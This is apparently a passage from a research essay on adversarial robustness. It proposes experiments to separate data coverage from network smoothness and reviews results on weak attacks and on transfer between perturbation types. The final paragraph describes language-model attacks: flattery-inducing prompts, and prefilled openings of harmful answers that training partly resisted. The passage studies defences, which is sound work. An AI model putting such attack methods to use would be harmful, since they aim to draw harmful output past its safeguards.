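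*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* trained networks on the CIFAR-10 test images themselves and reached 99.99% robust accuracy on them. This shows that an ordinary network can represent a robust classifier for these images. It doesn't separate coverage from smoothness, because the training both added data points at the test images and smoothed the network's output around them.

### Matching the slope of an adversarially trained network

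The same paper comes closest to a slope-matching experiment. On CIFAR-10, the model trained with the paper's gradient penalty had nearly the same Lipschitz constant as the adversarially trained model but only half the robust accuracy. The difference remained under a stronger attack that targets each wrong label (19.2% for the gradient penalty, 42.1% for adversarial training), so a weak attack doesn't explain it.

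The match was accidental, though, and the paper reports a single training run per method. Two networks can also have the same average slope but very different spreads around it. A proper experiment would adjust the penalty until the whole distribution of slopes on held-out images matched, correct for output scale, and repeat this over several random starts. Clean accuracy should match as well.

Even then, a robust accuracy of 42% against 19% would count against smoothing only in the narrow sense of a small Lipschitz constant. The networks could still differ in curvature, so researchers would need to match them again, this time on the linearity error γ that Qin and colleagues measured.

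### Predicting which images fail

The last design needs no new training. For each network k and test image i, let p be the chance that an attack succeeds, and fit

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=a_k+b\,D_i+c\,\log L_{ik}+e\,A_i$$

D is the image's distance from the training set, L is the local Lipschitz constant around it, and A measures how ambiguous it looks, for example the share of people who give it another label. Leaving out A could make distance appear to explain failures that ambiguity causes. If the coverage explanation is right, b, the coefficient on D, should stay positive after L is added to the model. If the smoothing explanation is right, b should fall to about zero.

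The constant a_k matters because pooling different kinds of network can hide or reverse a trend (Simpson's paradox). Kim and colleagues found that boundary thickness correlated strongly with the robust generalisation gap among networks with ordinary adversarial training, as Yang and colleagues had reported, but the rank correlation across all training methods was −0.02. Local Lipschitz constants predicted robust accuracy better than they predicted the generalisation gap.

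A positive b would not be conclusive, because the search for L is imprecise and distance may be a proxy for whatever part of the slope the search missed. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had the same problem with sharpness and complexity in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*. They tested 16 pairs of measures and found that a pair's success at explaining generalization depended heavily on the size of the perturbation used to measure sharpness. When a pair failed, they couldn't tell whether the measures were poor or a third factor was missing. Repeating the search for L from several starting points would at least show how imprecise it is.

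### Other ways to get a misleading answer

Weak attacks remain the most serious danger in these experiments. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained an MNIST network against three kinds of attack. It appeared to resist them, but attacks that use no gradients cut its accuracy to about 50%. Tramèr and Boneh also examined a network trained only against attacks that limit the change to each pixel, and found that its first layer ignored pixel values below a threshold. This is direct evidence for the thresholds that seemed to explain the failures on grey digits. Because the loss is flat up to the threshold and then jumps, a slope measured at the image would make the network look very smooth.

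Differences in model size can also distort the results. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) found that most measures worked well when training set size changed, but none reliably predicted the effect of changing a network's width or depth. It is safer to compare networks of one design first, then repeat the experiment with another. A fair comparison would also give every method the same number of tuning attempts and the same number of gradient calculations, since seven-step PGD training calculates about eight gradients for every weight update.

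The choice of distance measure alone can determine the result. An image shifted by two pixels is far from the original in pixel space but close to it in most feature spaces, so researchers should choose the measure before they see any results.

Finally, test attacks shouldn't come from the process that supplied the training points. The diffusion attack in Hu and colleagues' comparison had this problem. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) is a useful template. It takes networks trained against one kind of perturbation and tests them with four attacks under each of three size limits, plus ordinary image corruptions.

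### Transfer between kinds of attack

Testing a network against a kind of attack it never trained on can also help separate the explanations. If robustness came only from the added points, it should not extend beyond the regions those points cover, whereas if it came from a gentler slope, it should extend to any attack that relies on the same slopes.

Two common limits on an attack make a good test, one capping the change to each pixel value and the other capping the sum of all the changes. *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p≥1* (2019) compared attacks under these limits in four settings, and in every setting, none of the changes made under one limit satisfied the other.

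Tramèr and Boneh trained CIFAR-10 networks under each limit, with caps of 4/255 on the change to each value and 2,000/255 on the total change. An attack that changes all 3,072 values by 4/255 has a total change of 48, about six times the second cap, so a network trained under the total cap never saw such inputs. It still classified 53.4% of them correctly, which literal coverage can't explain. A network trained on per-value attacks scored 71.0%, and a standard network scored zero.

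Transfer in the other direction was much worse. The network trained on per-value attacks kept only 16.4% accuracy when the attacker could use either kind. This may be because, in a linear model, per-value attacks exploit the sum of the slopes over all pixels, while total-change attacks exploit the few steepest ones. Suppose training limits the score change from one kind of attack to at most c. With these caps on attack size, training on total-change attacks limits the effect of a per-value attack to about 6c. Training on per-value attacks limits the effect of a total-change attack only to about 500c, or about 64c if no pixel value can change by more than its full range. Real networks aren't linear, but slopes alone produce an asymmetry in the observed direction in the linear model.

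Blended attacks give similar evidence. Tramèr and Boneh proved that a model that is linear near the data and resists both kinds of attack also resists blends of them, such as half of each. Against these blends, the accuracy of their network trained on both kinds fell only from 61.1% to 58.0%. The proof doesn't cover blends of per-value changes with rotations and shifts of the image. Against those blends, the accuracy of a network trained on both fell from 65.7% to 56.0%.

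Robustness hardly transferred between rotations and per-value changes. Networks trained on rotated and shifted images had 0.0% accuracy against per-value attacks. Both explanations allow for this, since a rotated image lies far outside the perturbation ball and a rotation moves the input in different directions. Tramèr and Boneh also studied an artificial classification problem from Tsipras and colleagues. They proved that no classifier's accuracy on it, averaged over a per-value attack and a total-change attack, can be better than guessing. Resisting one attack requires a single strong feature, and resisting the other requires many weak ones. Transfer can therefore fail because of which features the network relies on, even if the network is smooth and has plenty of data.

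Training against one kind of attack can make a network more vulnerable to others. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, tested 32 attacks of five types on networks trained with 100 classes of ImageNet. Training against strong elastic deformations, which warp the image, improved accuracy against strong deformations but lowered it against every other type of attack. They found this only because they tested each attack at a range of sizes. If adversarial training worked purely by coverage, adding points in one region shouldn't remove protection in another.

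A sixth experiment could use a grid like theirs. For each pair of training and test attack types, researchers would measure how close the training inputs came to the test attack's inputs and how much training reduced the slope in the directions the test attack uses. They could then check which measurement better predicts the transfer.

Transfer also fails outside photographs. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) compared PGD, which slightly changes every pixel of a program's image, with an attack that makes a few edits to the program and preserves its structure. Training on the program edits gave no robustness against PGD, and training on PGD gave no consistent robustness against the edits.

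In language models, robustness sometimes transfers between attacks that look nothing alike. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) trained Gemma-3-27B, an open model, to resist prompts that invite flattery. This also cut the success rate of attacks that write the opening of a harmful answer for the model, from 0.52 to 0.34. Other combinations made the model worse. According to the paper, transfer depends on whether the behaviour learned for one threat is also the right response to the other. Measuring the distance between prompts and the model's slope would not show this, so an experiment on language models would also have to record which behaviour the model learned.
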